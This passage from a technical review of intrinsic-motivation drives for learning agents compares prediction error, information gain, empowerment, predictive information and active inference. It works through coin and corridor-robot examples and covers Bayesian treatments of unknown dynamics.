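Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer proposed learning progress as a reward for developmental robots in 2004, and extended the work with Verena Hafner in 2007. The measure depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the world. If a pattern is too complex for the agent's predictor to learn, the prediction error does not fall, and the agent treats the pattern like noise. Schmidhuber accepts this consequence, noting that the reward discourages the agent from spending much effort on such patterns.

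### Information gain

An agent can also measure what it has learned by how far its beliefs have moved. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its dynamics, such as the probability that "forward" moves the robot. The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over $\theta$, and information gain is the relative entropy between the new beliefs and the old ones:

$$IG_t = D\bigl(q(\theta \mid m_{t+1})\,\|\,q(\theta \mid m_t)\bigr)$$

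In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) rewarded an agent for learning how its actions affect its environment. The agent counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used the counts to estimate the probabilities of those transitions. Its reward was the amount by which the latest observation changed the estimates, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the change in entropy, or the relative entropy between the new and old estimates. An action that always has the same result soon brings no reward because its estimate stops changing, while the reward for an action with random results shrinks as the counts grow.

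The smaller of the two test worlds had ten states and ten actions. Nine states were fully predictable, while every action in the tenth sent the agent to a random state. After 1,024 steps, the curious agents had much worse models than an agent that acted at random, with total errors (measured as relative entropy from the true probabilities) of about 65 and 68, against 3 for the random agent. They had not yet found where there was something to learn. By 16,384 steps they were ahead, and after 262,144 their error was 0.35, against 1.07 for the random agent. In a world with 100 states and 100 actions, the curious agent reached a nearly complete model in 26 million steps, while random search needed 1.6 billion.

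The speed-up is impressive, but the only state worth studying in these worlds was also the only random one. An agent rewarded for prediction error would have gone there too, so the experiments cannot show whether the tested agent was seeking knowledge or just noise.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, gave information gain a fully Bayesian form. Their agent starts with a possibly infinite list of environments and a probability for each, and acts to gather as much information as possible about which one is real. They show that the agent "does not consider noise to be information".

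### Separating noise from ignorance

Before it acts, an agent does not know what it will observe, so it has to average the information gain over the observations it thinks possible. For an action $a$ and memory $m$, the expected gain is

$$\sum_s q(s \mid a,m)\int q(\theta \mid s,a,m)\,\log_2\frac{q(\theta \mid s,a,m)}{q(\theta \mid m)}\,d\theta$$

This is the mutual information $I_q(S;\Theta \mid a,m)$ between the coming observation and the parameters. Biehl and colleagues define the knowledge-seeking drive this way for whole sequences of future actions. They note that the same quantity is a term in some versions of expected free energy, the score that active inference uses.

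Bayes' rule turns the ratio inside the logarithm around:

$$\frac{q(\theta \mid s,a,m)}{q(\theta \mid m)} = \frac{q(s \mid \theta,a,m)}{q(s \mid a,m)}$$

(This step assumes that choosing an action does not by itself tell the agent anything about $\theta$.) Substituting the right-hand side and separating the two logarithms gives

$$I_q(S;\Theta \mid a,m) = H_q(S \mid a,m) - \int q(\theta \mid m)\,H_q(S \mid \theta,a,m)\,d\theta$$

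The term $H_q(S \mid a,m)$ is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe. The integral is the uncertainty it expects would remain if it knew the true parameters. This remaining uncertainty is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which more experience with this model cannot remove. The difference between the two terms is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and it equals the expected information gain.

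Prediction error confuses the two because the surprise an agent expects, by its own model, is the total:

$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{noise} + \text{expected information gain}$$

An agent that maximises surprise is rewarded equally for surprise due to its own ignorance and surprise due to noise, but learning reduces only the ignorance. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares this entropy-seeking agent with an information-seeking agent, which is rewarded only for information gain. The entropy-seeking agent does poorly in random environments because noise distracts it from working out which environment it is in, a problem that the information-seeking agent avoids. In a deterministic environment with a fully observed state, the noise term is zero, so maximising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected information gain.

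*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives a third form of the expected gain. It is the average relative entropy between the prediction under each possible environment and the agent's overall prediction, with each environment weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it. An experiment is therefore informative if the hypotheses the agent still takes seriously predict different results.

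Suppose the corridor robot assigns equal probability to the lamp switch working perfectly and to its being dead. If the switch is dead, the readings are bright half the time whatever the robot does. If the robot sends the command "on", it expects a bright reading with probability 0.75, so its total uncertainty about the reading is 0.81 bits. Noise contributes 0 bits if the switch works and 1 bit if it is dead, which averages to 0.5 bits. The expected information gain is the difference between the total uncertainty and this average, about 0.31 bits.

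What counts as noise depends on the model and on what $\theta$ includes. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails looks completely random to a learner that can only estimate one fixed probability of heads. In the definition of Biehl and colleagues, $\theta$ covers the environment dynamics, the sensor dynamics and the initial distribution, but not a robot's current position. A robot that knows its corridor perfectly but doesn't know where it is in the corridor therefore expects no information gain from looking at a landmark, and its uncertainty about its position counts as noise.

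### A coin of unknown bias

A coin is about the simplest environment with both kinds of uncertainty. Its parameter $\theta$ is the probability of heads, and the agent starts with a uniform prior, meaning it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

For the first toss it gives heads a probability of 1/2, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. If it knew $\theta$, its uncertainty would be the entropy of a coin with that bias, and the average of this entropy over all biases is $1/(2\ln 2)$, or about 0.72 bits. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.28 bits. The definition in terms of beliefs gives the same answer. Seeing heads changes the agent's distribution over $\theta$ from a flat line to the slope $2\theta$, and the relative entropy between them is

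$$\int_0^1 2\theta\,\log_2(2\theta)\,d\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, the agent gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The table is for a coin that has so far landed heads exactly half the time.

| Tosses so far | Expected surprise of the next toss (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
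| 10 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |

The surprise from tossing a fair coin never falls, but the information gain almost disappears. After 1,000 tosses, an agent rewarded for surprise still receives 1 bit per toss, more than a thousand times the information gain. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the average surprise settles near 0.47 bits instead of 1. Learning progress shrinks as information gain does. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more toss improves the model's fit to the full history by about 0.007 bits.

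After a large number $n$ of tosses, the expected gain from the next toss is close to $0.72/n$ bits, for any coin that sometimes lands on each side. The total gain grows without limit, but very slowly, since the agent has to quadruple its total number of tosses to gain one more bit about the coin's bias.

A result of Bialek and Tishby confirms this rate. They show that when $K$ unknown parameters govern a stream of data, the predictive information in $N$ observations grows as $\frac{K}{2}\ln N$ nats and equals the information the data provide about the underlying model. *Predictability, complexity and learning* identifies the learning curve with the derivative of the predictive information. For the coin, $K=1$, so this derivative is $1/(2N)$ nats per toss, or $0.72/N$ bits.

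Information gain eventually stops rewarding noise, but an agent may harm itself before then. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, simulated agents in a grid with slippery ice, where movements had random results, and lava, which killed them. The agent driven by information gain discovered more of the grid than any other, but it kept returning to the ice to learn its probabilities and often slid into the lava. A likely reason is that this agent gave heavy weight to its first observations, so predictable cells stopped being rewarding after very few visits while the ice kept changing its estimates.

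### When there is nothing left to learn

Mantiuk and colleagues also describe a child with two new toys. One lights up whenever the child presses a button, and the other flickers at random. Suppose an agent has played with both long enough to know their probabilities exactly. The first toy's light stays on while the agent holds the button down, and the second toy's light is on half the time. The drives then have the following values, in bits per step.

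| Drive | Button toy | Flickering toy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (as surprise) | 0 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive information (one step) | 0 to 1, depending on how the agent presses | 0 |
| Empowerment (one step) | 1 | 0 |

An agent driven by information gain or learning progress loses interest in both toys once it has nothing more to learn from them. An agent driven by empowerment continues to value the button, however familiar it becomes, because pressing it still controls the light. Neither kind of drive replaces the other, because an agent must know what the button does before it can calculate the button's value for empowerment, and information gain gives it a reason to find out.

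The drives also differ in whether they need a learner. Predictive information can be defined from the true dynamics and a policy, just as empowerment can be defined from the true dynamics and a set of actions. An engineer who knew $p$ could calculate either one for a robot that has no model. Prediction error, learning progress and information gain are undefined for such a robot, because they compare what happens with a model's forecast, or compare a model with an earlier version of it. If an agent's model equals the true dynamics, its expected surprise comes only from noise, so an agent that maximised this surprise would seek out only randomness.

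Even predictive information changes when an agent calculates it from its beliefs. If the agent knows the coin's bias, one toss carries no information about the next. Under the uniform prior, the second toss matches the first with probability 2/3, and the mutual information between them is about 0.08 bits. The mutual information between the first toss and all later ones is 0.28 bits, which equals the information gain because an endless run of tosses would reveal the bias exactly. The tosses are actually independent, so all of this predictive information comes from the agent's uncertainty about the bias.

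## Why so many analyses assume known dynamics

In most of the empowerment work described so far, the agent had the true dynamics from the start, even though researchers in this field want agents to manage by themselves. One reason, as Biehl and colleagues note, is that known dynamics simplify computation. The assumption also follows from how researchers define some of the drives and what they want their experiments to show.

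### Empowerment is a property of the channel

Empowerment is a channel capacity, so it does not depend on what the agent knows about the channel. A robot that has never moved has the same empowerment as an identical robot in the same place that has practised for a year.

In a short passage on "model acquisition", Salge and colleagues say that learning these probabilities is, strictly speaking, outside the empowerment formalism. The agent may have the model in advance or acquire it by one of many techniques. But they add that an agent will often have to learn its model while already following its empowerment, so researchers have to treat model learning and empowerment together.

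Much of the early work assumed that the agent had somehow obtained a good enough model. One exception was a 2008 experiment by Klyubin and colleagues with an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, whose model came from actions and camera readings recorded while it moved its head in a regular pattern. Even there, the robot did not use empowerment to select the actions that produced the data.

This reason does not apply to information gain, whose definition already contains the agent's beliefs.

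### Exact calculation needs the whole table

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome of every action sequence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes earlier studies as essentially limited to small, discrete worlds with known transition probabilities. Even an earlier study of pole balancing divided the pole's continuous motion into discrete states and used known probabilities. Jung and colleagues wanted to remove both limits, and their agents learn the transitions from experience.

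They nevertheless introduce empowerment using a world whose dynamics are known. A taxi moves around a grid of 25 cells, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and delivers the passenger to another. The taxi's cell, the passenger's location (which may be the taxi) and the destination together define 500 states. The taxi has six actions, and one move in five goes in a random direction. Three-step empowerment requires the outcomes of 216 action sequences from each state, so a full table has 54 million entries, though most are zero.

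The resulting values range from about 2.2 bits (equivalent to nearly 5 reliable outcomes) to about 4.0 bits (nearly 16). Empowerment is higher near a waiting passenger because picking the passenger up gives the taxi another way to change the world. Nobody had told the agent that passengers mattered, but the table already included the result of picking one up.

Tracking a hidden state also takes little computation when the dynamics are known. The corridor from the first section has 20 states (ten cells, with the lamp on or off). A robot that knows the dynamics can calculate the new probability of each state from the previous 20 probabilities, its latest action and its latest reading, so it doesn't need to store earlier actions and readings. If it doesn't know the dynamics, its estimate of them depends on which states it passed through, so the exact update that Biehl and colleagues derive sums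 over every possible sequence of hidden states. After ten readings there are $20^{10}$ of these, or about 10 trillion.

### Separating the drive from the learner

Suppose two robots with different drives explore the same building, and one settles in the hall while the other keeps moving. If both were learning as they went, the difference might come from their drives or from one having a better model. Giving both robots the true dynamics rules out a difference in their models.

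Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, use this approach to compare drives. They propose the maximum occupancy principle, on which an agent should make its future path through actions and states as varied as possible. The best policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\beta\,H(S' \mid s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right)$$

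Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights on varied actions and varied outcomes, and $V^*(s')$ is the long-run value of the next state. The agent needs the true probabilities $p$ to calculate the sum, the entropy $H$, and the values $V^*$. In the small test worlds, the agent solves for all the values before it takes a step. It also observes its exact state, including its remaining energy.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that they could solve their two examples exactly, without approximations that might have obscured the agents' behaviour. In the first, a grid of four rooms with food, an agent that maximised empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, while the occupancy agent roamed much more widely. In the second, a pole hinged to a cart, the empowerment agent held the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side. An agent that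 minimised expected free energy, the score from active inference, varied its behaviour much less than the occupancy agent in both examples.

They later trained a simulated four-legged robot without giving it the transition probabilities, and the occupancy drive still produced varied movement. In the main version, $\beta$ was zero, so the intrinsic reward depended only on the robot's own policy and needed no estimate of $p$. They compared this robot with an agent rewarded for staying alive, so their comparisons with empowerment and expected free energy come only from worlds with known dynamics.

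Assuming known dynamics to isolate a drive is reasonable for studying drives that concern control or variety, but it excludes drives that concern learning, including the information-gain term in some versions of expected free energy. The finding that expected free energy leads to deterministic behaviour therefore concerns agents with nothing left to learn about the dynamics.

### Closed-form results need equations

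Someone who wants to prove a general result about a drive needs an expression to work with. For Tiomkin and colleagues, that expression is the sensitivity of the state at step $s$ to a small action at an earlier step $r$:

$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r} = \nabla f(x_{s-1})\cdots\nabla f(x_{r+1})\,g(x_r)$$

where $f$ describes how the system moves by itself and $g$ how actions affect it. The connection they found between empowerment and Lyapunov exponents comes from this product. They could not have derived it from a table of recorded movements.

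For the pendulum, they differentiated the known equations of motion analytically. With a half-second horizon and one-millisecond steps, the longest products contained about 500 matrices. They say that if $f$ were unknown, numerical differentiation would work, by changing the state slightly and measuring the effect. This is easy in a simulator that can restart from any state, but much harder with a physical pendulum, because somebody would have to return it to almost exactly the same angle and speed for each measurement.

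### The assumption inside a formula

An agent can be uncertain about a great deal and still have the true dynamics. The standard example is the 2015 version of active inference by Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, and colleagues. Their agent does not see the state of its world and has to infer it from its readings, so it looks like an agent in an unfamiliar environment. When Biehl and colleagues reconstructed the mathematics, they made explicit what the agent already knows:

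$$q(e' \mid a,e) = p(e' \mid a,e) = \mathbf{B}(a)_{e'e} \qquad\qquad q(s \mid e) = p(s \mid e) = \mathbf{A}_{se}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}(a)$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ holds the probabilities of each reading in each state. The assumption is the first equals sign in each equation, which sets the agent's model $q$ equal to the physical probabilities $p$. This also requires the model to have the same states as the world, so the robot could not model its ten-cell corridor as three cells.

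The agent's beliefs about the present state form a vector $\mathbf{x}_{t-1}$, with one probability for each state. To predict what a sequence of actions will do, it multiplies this vector by the matrices:

$$\mathbf{x}_\tau = \mathbf{B}(a_\tau)\cdots\mathbf{B}(a_t)\,\mathbf{x}_{t-1} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{o}_\tau = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{x}_\tau$$

where $\mathbf{o}_\tau$ gives the predicted probabilities of the readings at a later time $\tau$. The score of the action sequence is then

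$$\sum_\tau\Bigl[-H(S_\tau \mid E_\tau) - D(\mathbf{o}_\tau\,\|\,\mathbf{C}_\tau)\Bigr]$$

The first term penalises states in which the sensor is noisy, and the second penalises readings that differ from a preferred distribution $\mathbf{C}_\tau$, which the designer supplies. Both terms use the true matrices.

Suppose the corridor robot knows that it is in cell 3 and that a "forward" command works eight times in ten. It predicts that after two such commands it will be in cell 5 with probability 0.64, in cell 4 with 0.32 and in cell 3 with 0.04. It can't be sure where it will stop, but its probabilities are correct. A robot that had never tried the command, and gave it an even chance of working, would predict 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

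The 2015 score contains no reward for learning the matrices. A 2016 version treats $\mathbf{A}$, $\mathbf{B}$ and the initial state probabilities as unknown parameters, so the agent has to learn how its world works as well as what state it is in.

### Four grades of ignorance

"Unknown environment" can therefore mean quite different things. The table orders agents by how much they know about the dynamics.

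| What the agent knows | What it has to infer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics and the current state | Nothing | The 2005 empowerment maze; the pendulum of Tiomkin and colleagues; the taxi of Jung and colleagues; the comparison of drives by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues |
| The dynamics, but not the state | The state | Friston and colleagues, 2015 |
| The form of the dynamics, but not the parameters | The parameters, and the state if it is hidden | Friston and colleagues, 2016; the general agent of Biehl and colleagues; the learning agents of Jung and colleagues |
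| Only the possible actions and sensor values | Everything else | Universal reinforcement learning; roughly, the four-legged robot of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues |

The order is not perfect, because an agent can know its state without knowing the dynamics, and vice versa. The curious agents that Storck and colleagues built in 1995 always knew which state they were in but had to learn every transition probability, while the 2015 active inference agent knew the transition probabilities but had to infer its state.

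The third grade covers a wide range. Biehl and colleagues give their general agent the sets of actions and sensor values, the number of hidden states, the diagram of what influences what, and a prior distribution over the parameters. In the corridor, with its 20 states and four commands, that leaves 1,559 independent probabilities to learn. If the designer also tells the robot that its wheels slip equally often in every cell and that its sensor errs equally often in light and dark, there may be only two left to learn. Both cases count as "unknown parameters", but the robot could learn the second set in an afternoon.

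At the fourth grade, the agent cannot assume that a small set of hidden states explains its readings. Biehl and colleagues show that their model can cover this case by treating each possible history of readings and actions as a separate state. The result matches a finite version of universal reinforcement learning, a theory of agents that must cope with any environment in a very large class. Even these agents start with a prior over environments, because without one they would have no basis for expecting the next reading to resemble earlier ones.

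### What known dynamics leave out

The assumption is often reasonable. The rules of a board game or video game are available to a program that plays it. For a robot, assuming known dynamics shows how a drive would make it behave once learning was complete. If the behavior is silly even then, a better model will not help. Empowerment, for example, may favor a tiny finger movement over crossing the room because the finger movement carries more bits.

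A good result with known dynamics is weaker evidence, because an agent that has to learn the dynamics may never learn enough to reproduce it. An analysis that starts from $p$ leaves out the steps needed to learn it. The taxi would need at least 3,000 steps to try every action once in every state, and one trial is not enough to estimate a probability. In the larger world that Storck and colleagues tested, even the curious agent needed 26 million steps.

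Learning the dynamics can also be dangerous, as well as slow. An agent that knows $p$ can work out that a fall or a predator would end its options and avoid both from the first step, whereas an agent that is still learning $p$ may have to fall to find this out. Salge and colleagues touch on this risk when they say that empowerment will respond properly to a dangerous change in the dynamics if the agent can obtain a model of the change without being destroyed.

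An agent also has to explore before it can measure its control, or it may repeat the corridor robot's mistake of modeling a working lamp switch as dead. A taxi that had tried its pick-up action only in empty cells, where it does nothing, would miss the gain in empowerment near a passenger that makes the known-dynamics example so appealing.

Even plentiful data can mislead if the agent always acts from habit. Suppose the corridor's lamp switch is dead, but a caretaker lights the corridor by day. A robot that sends "on" by day and "off" by night will record perfect agreement between its commands and its readings, so it will appear to have 1 bit of control when it has none. Salge and colleagues define empowerment by what happens when someone sets the action independently, and they require that the action and the reading have no common cause. A designer who has $p$ can calculate what would happen,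 but the robot has to test it by sending "on" at night.

Finally, empowerment estimated from a model built on little data can be too high or too low. Jung and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a world of three states and two actions, A and D. In state 1, A keeps the agent in place with probability 0.9 and moves it to state 2 with probability 0.1, while D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. In state 2, A keeps the agent in place and D moves it to state 3, which it cannot leave. The true two-step empowerment of state 1 is about 1.12 bits.

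Suppose a learner tries each action once in each state and sees the most likely result every time. If it uses the observed frequencies as its model, every action looks perfectly reliable, and it calculates $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. A more cautious learner might add one imaginary observation of each possible next state before computing the frequencies. It calculates about 0.02 bits from the same six observations.

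An agent that has to learn its environment's dynamics can mistake luck for control, or its own ignorance for randomness in the environment. Salge and colleagues describe both errors but leave open how an agent should tell a truly random state from one it does not yet know well. They suggest that an agent might explore to raise its calculated empowerment if it could model how exploring would improve its model, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

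## Replacing the true dynamics with the agent's beliefs

A Bayesian agent can represent the difference between a random world and an unfamiliar one because it assigns a probability to every version of the dynamics it considers possible, instead of relying on a single estimate. Biehl and colleagues build their framework around such an agent. They leave the environment arbitrary and never give the agent $p$. The agent scores actions only by what it believes they will do, and it forms those beliefs from a prior and its record of readings and actions.

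### The generative model

At step $t$ the agent's memory holds everything it has sensed and done so far:

$$m_t = (s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_{t-1})$$

To learn from this record, the agent needs a generative model, which is an internal probability model of how actions and hidden states produce sensor values. This model has the same structure as the environment's part of the perception-action loop, but with an unknown parameter in place of each true distribution.

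| Part of the environment | True distribution | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor dynamics | $p(s_t \mid e_t)$ | $q(s_t \mid e_t, \theta^1)$ |
| Environment dynamics | $p(e_t \mid a_t, e_{t-1})$ | $q(e_t \mid a_t, e_{t-1}, \theta^2)$ |
| Initial state | $p(e_0)$ | $q(e_0 \mid \theta^3)$ |

The three parameters $\theta = (\theta^1, \theta^2, \theta^3)$, whose superscripts are labels and not powers, make up one complete hypothesis about how the world works. The prior $q(\theta)$ gives each hypothesis a probability before the agent has any data.

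Actions have no causes in this model because the agent does not model its own decisions. It treats past actions as recorded facts and future actions as settings it can vary to see what would follow. The agent therefore learns nothing about the world merely by considering an action.

### One update and the forecast it gives

Suppose the corridor robot can see which cell it is in and knows that "stay" always works. It does not know $\theta$, the probability that "forward" moves it one cell, and starts with a uniform prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each result, which is $\theta$ for a move and $1-\theta$ for a slip. After three moves and one slip, the robot's beliefs are proportional to

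$$\theta^3(1-\theta)$$

Statisticians call this distribution Beta(4, 2). The two numbers are the counts of moves and slips, each plus one because the prior is uniform. The forecast for the next attempt is the distribution's mean, 4/6, or about 0.67. If the robot tries again and moves, the beliefs gain another factor of $\theta$ and become Beta(5, 2). The forecast then rises to 5/7, or about 0.71.

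So the update just adds one to a count. When a command has more than two possible results, the Dirichlet distribution works the same way, with one count for each result. Priors that keep their form when updated are called conjugate. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the agent keeps Dirichlet counts in discrete environments. It can't count transitions in continuous ones, so it trains several neural networks to predict the dynamics and starts them with equal weights. It then multiplies each network's weight by the probability that network gave to what actually happened.

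Forecasting two "forward" commands in a row requires averaging over $\theta$. The probability that both succeed is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^2\, q(\theta \mid m_t)\,d\theta = \frac{5 \times 6}{7 \times 8} \approx 0.54$$

The correct forecast is higher than the 0.51 obtained by squaring 5/7, because both results depend on the same unknown $\theta$. If the first command works, the wheels are probably more reliable than the robot estimated, so the second command is more likely to work too.

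### Complete posteriors

A posterior is a probability distribution given the data. Biehl and colleagues define a *complete posterior* as the agent's distribution over everything in the model that it has not observed: the parameters, the past and future hidden states, and the future readings. The agent has one complete posterior for each possible sequence of actions from now until $h$, the last step it considers. With four possible actions and three steps to plan, it has 64 complete posteriors.

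Each one is a product of two factors:

$$q(s_{t:h}, e_{0:h}, \theta \mid a_{t:h}, m_t) = \underbrace{q(s_{t:h}, e_{t:h} \mid a_{t:h}, e_{t-1}, \theta)}_{\text{predictive factor}}\;\underbrace{q(e_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid m_t)}_{\text{posterior factor}}$$

where $s_{t:h}$ is short for $s_t, \dots, s_h$. The predictive factor gives the consequences of the actions if $\theta$ were the truth and the world were now in state $e_{t-1}$. It comes straight from the generative model:

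$$\prod_{\tau=t}^{h} q(s_\tau \mid e_\tau, \theta^1)\,q(e_\tau \mid a_\tau, e_{\tau-1}, \theta^2)$$

This factor stays fixed as the agent gains experience, because a hypothesis has the same implications whether or not it is true. Experience changes only the posterior factor, which holds the agent's beliefs about the parameters and the states the world has passed through. All 64 complete posteriors share the posterior factor, so the agent has to update it only once per step.

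In the example with the wheels, the predictive factor for two successful moves is $\theta^2$, whether the robot has tried the command five times or five thousand. The posterior factor is Beta(5, 2). The integral above multiplies them and averages over $\theta$. When the state is hidden, the agent also has to average over the state it might be in:

$$q(s_{t:h} \mid a_{t:h}, m_t) = \int \sum_{e_{t-1}} q(s_{t:h} \mid a_{t:h}, e_{t-1}, \theta)\,q(e_{t-1}, \theta \mid m_t)\,d\theta$$

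This is the agent's forecast of its readings, and it can calculate the forecast without access to $p$.

### Drives as functions of beliefs

Biehl and colleagues define an intrinsic motivation as a function $\mathfrak{M}$ that takes the set of complete posteriors and a sequence of future actions, and returns a number:

$$\hat{Q}(a_{t:h}, m_t) = \mathfrak{M}\bigl(q(\cdot \mid \cdot, m_t),\, a_{t:h}\bigr)$$

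$\hat{Q}$ is an action-value function, which gives each action sequence a score. The hat marks the score as an estimate from present beliefs. Every drive can now be written without the true dynamics. Each requires only certain marginals of the posterior, which are the distributions that remain after summing or integrating over the other variables.

| Drive | Score | Marginals it needs |
|---|---|---|
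| Empowerment | $\max_{q(a_{k+1:h})} I_q(A_{k+1:h}; S_h \mid a_{t:k}, m_t)$ | The forecast of the last reading, for every way of continuing after step $k$ |
| Predictive information | $I_q(S_{t:k}; S_{k+1:h} \mid a_{t:h}, m_t)$ | The joint forecast of all the readings |
| Information gain | $I_q(S_{t:h}; \Theta \mid a_{t:h}, m_t)$ | The same joint forecast, and the beliefs about $\theta$ before and after each possible series of readings |
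| Expected free energy (intrinsic part) | $-H_q(S_{t:h} \mid E_{t:h}, a_{t:h}, m_t) + I_q(S_{t:h}; \Theta \mid a_{t:h}, m_t)$ | All of the above for information gain, and the forecasts of hidden states and of readings given those states |

For empowerment, the agent scores the actions up to step $k$ by how much control it would have afterwards. For predictive information, $k$ divides the future readings in half. The marginals overlap a lot, so most of the code for one drive will also work for the others.

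For the robot with Beta(5, 2) beliefs, the sequence "forward, forward" has an information gain of about 0.18 bits and a predictive information of about 0.51 bits. "Stay, stay" scores zero on both, because the robot already knows what it will see.

In this form, the empowerment formula penalises actions with uncertain results even when the agent will see the result at once. Say the same robot can use only "stay" and "forward", and scores its next command by how much control it will then have over its position one step later. "Stay" scores 0.52 bits and "forward" scores 0.35, although the corridor is the same in both cells. The scores differ because the formula leaves out the reading that the robot will receive between the two commands. It treats the robot as still unsure whether the first "forward" worked when it chooses the second command. If the calculation included that reading, both would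 score about 0.52. One remedy comes from Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which, as *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) explains, makes the agent's posterior part of the state. A plan can then allow for what the agent will have learned by each step.

Learning progress does not fit the definition as it stands, because Schmidhuber's version tests the old and new models on the same past data, but $\mathfrak{M}$ receives only the agent's current beliefs, not that data. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that a motivation might depend directly on memory, and leave open whether their definition is general enough. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) gives the drives a different common form, treating active inference, empowerment and several others as variations on maximising entropy under constraints.

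### The link to universal reinforcement learning

The best-known agent in universal reinforcement learning is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter designed to maximise reward in any computable environment, though no computer can run it exactly. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior probability, higher for those that a shorter program can describe, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The model of Biehl and colleagues yields a finite version of this agent's beliefs when the whole history serves as the environment state, so that $e_{t-1} = m_t$. The next state is then the old history with one more action and one more reading at the end. The agent knows the action, so only the reading is left to predict. Separate sensor dynamics become superfluous and $\theta^1$ drops out, while $\theta^3$ now describes the first reading. For a countable list of hypotheses, the forecast and the update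 are

$$q(s_t \mid a_t, m_t) = \sum_\theta q(s_t \mid a_t, m_t, \theta)\,q(\theta \mid m_t)$$

$$q(\theta \mid m_{t+1}) = \frac{q(s_t \mid a_t, m_t, \theta)}{q(s_t \mid a_t, m_t)}\,q(\theta \mid m_t)$$

These equations come from *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, where each $\theta$ is a possible environment and its probability is a weight. A hypothesis gains weight when it gives the reading a higher probability than the weighted average over all the hypotheses. The robot that was undecided between a working lamp switch and a dead one assigned probability 0.75 to a bright reading after "on". If it then reads "bright", the weight of the working switch rises to $0.5 \times 1/0.75$, about 0.67, and the weight of the dead one falls to 0.33.

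Treating the agent's history as the state also leaves no part of the state hidden, since the agent has observed its own history. But no history occurs twice, so counting what follows each one separately would be useless. The agent can learn only if its hypotheses apply to more than one history, as "the switch is dead" does.

Hutter's agent and the agent of Biehl and colleagues match in their beliefs and forecasts. But Hutter's agent chooses among policies, which can react to later readings, while the agent of Biehl and colleagues scores fixed sequences of actions.

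Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim a closer connection between the two fields. They study Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions, and argue that it maximises an approximate form of empowerment as its behaviour approaches AIXI's. Their approximation equals the true mutual information minus a penalty for the difference between the agent's predicted policy and the optimal one. Learning shrinks the penalty to zero, which makes the approximation accurate. This doesn't seem to establish the claim in the title, because an accurate estimate of empowerment can still be low, and nothing in this step moves the agent to states where it is high. The paper reports no experiments.

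### What the agent still has to be given

The designer still has to supply the lists of commands and readings, the model's structure and a prior. If a failing sensor returned an error code that was not on the list of readings, the model could not represent it.

An agent could infer the structure too, but Biehl and colleagues note that a single Bayesian network could then no longer represent its whole model. Later work on active inference relaxes the assumption of a fixed structure. The navigating agent in *Exploring and Learning Structure* (2024) enlarges its probability tables when it meets something new. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), the agent learns for 600 steps, then a procedure called Bayesian model reduction deletes hidden states that the evidence does not support, along with the actions tied to them.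 *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) is closest in spirit to information gain, because its agent holds probabilities for several alternative structures and chooses actions that should show which is right. However, the agent must learn a model of the world and of what its actions do before it can reason this way.

Many agents are given more prior knowledge than the framework requires. As recently as 2026, the agent in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* learned its environment's dynamics but had a fixed model of how states produce observations.

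The model also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a switch has worked 100 times out of 100 and then breaks. Under a uniform prior, the robot needs to see 100 failures before it estimates a 50% chance that the switch will work, because it counts old successes as heavily as new failures.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. After four moves and one slip, the robot with a uniform prior forecast success with probability 0.71. A robot that started from Beta(20, 20), a strong belief that the wheels work about half the time, would forecast 0.53 from the same five trials.

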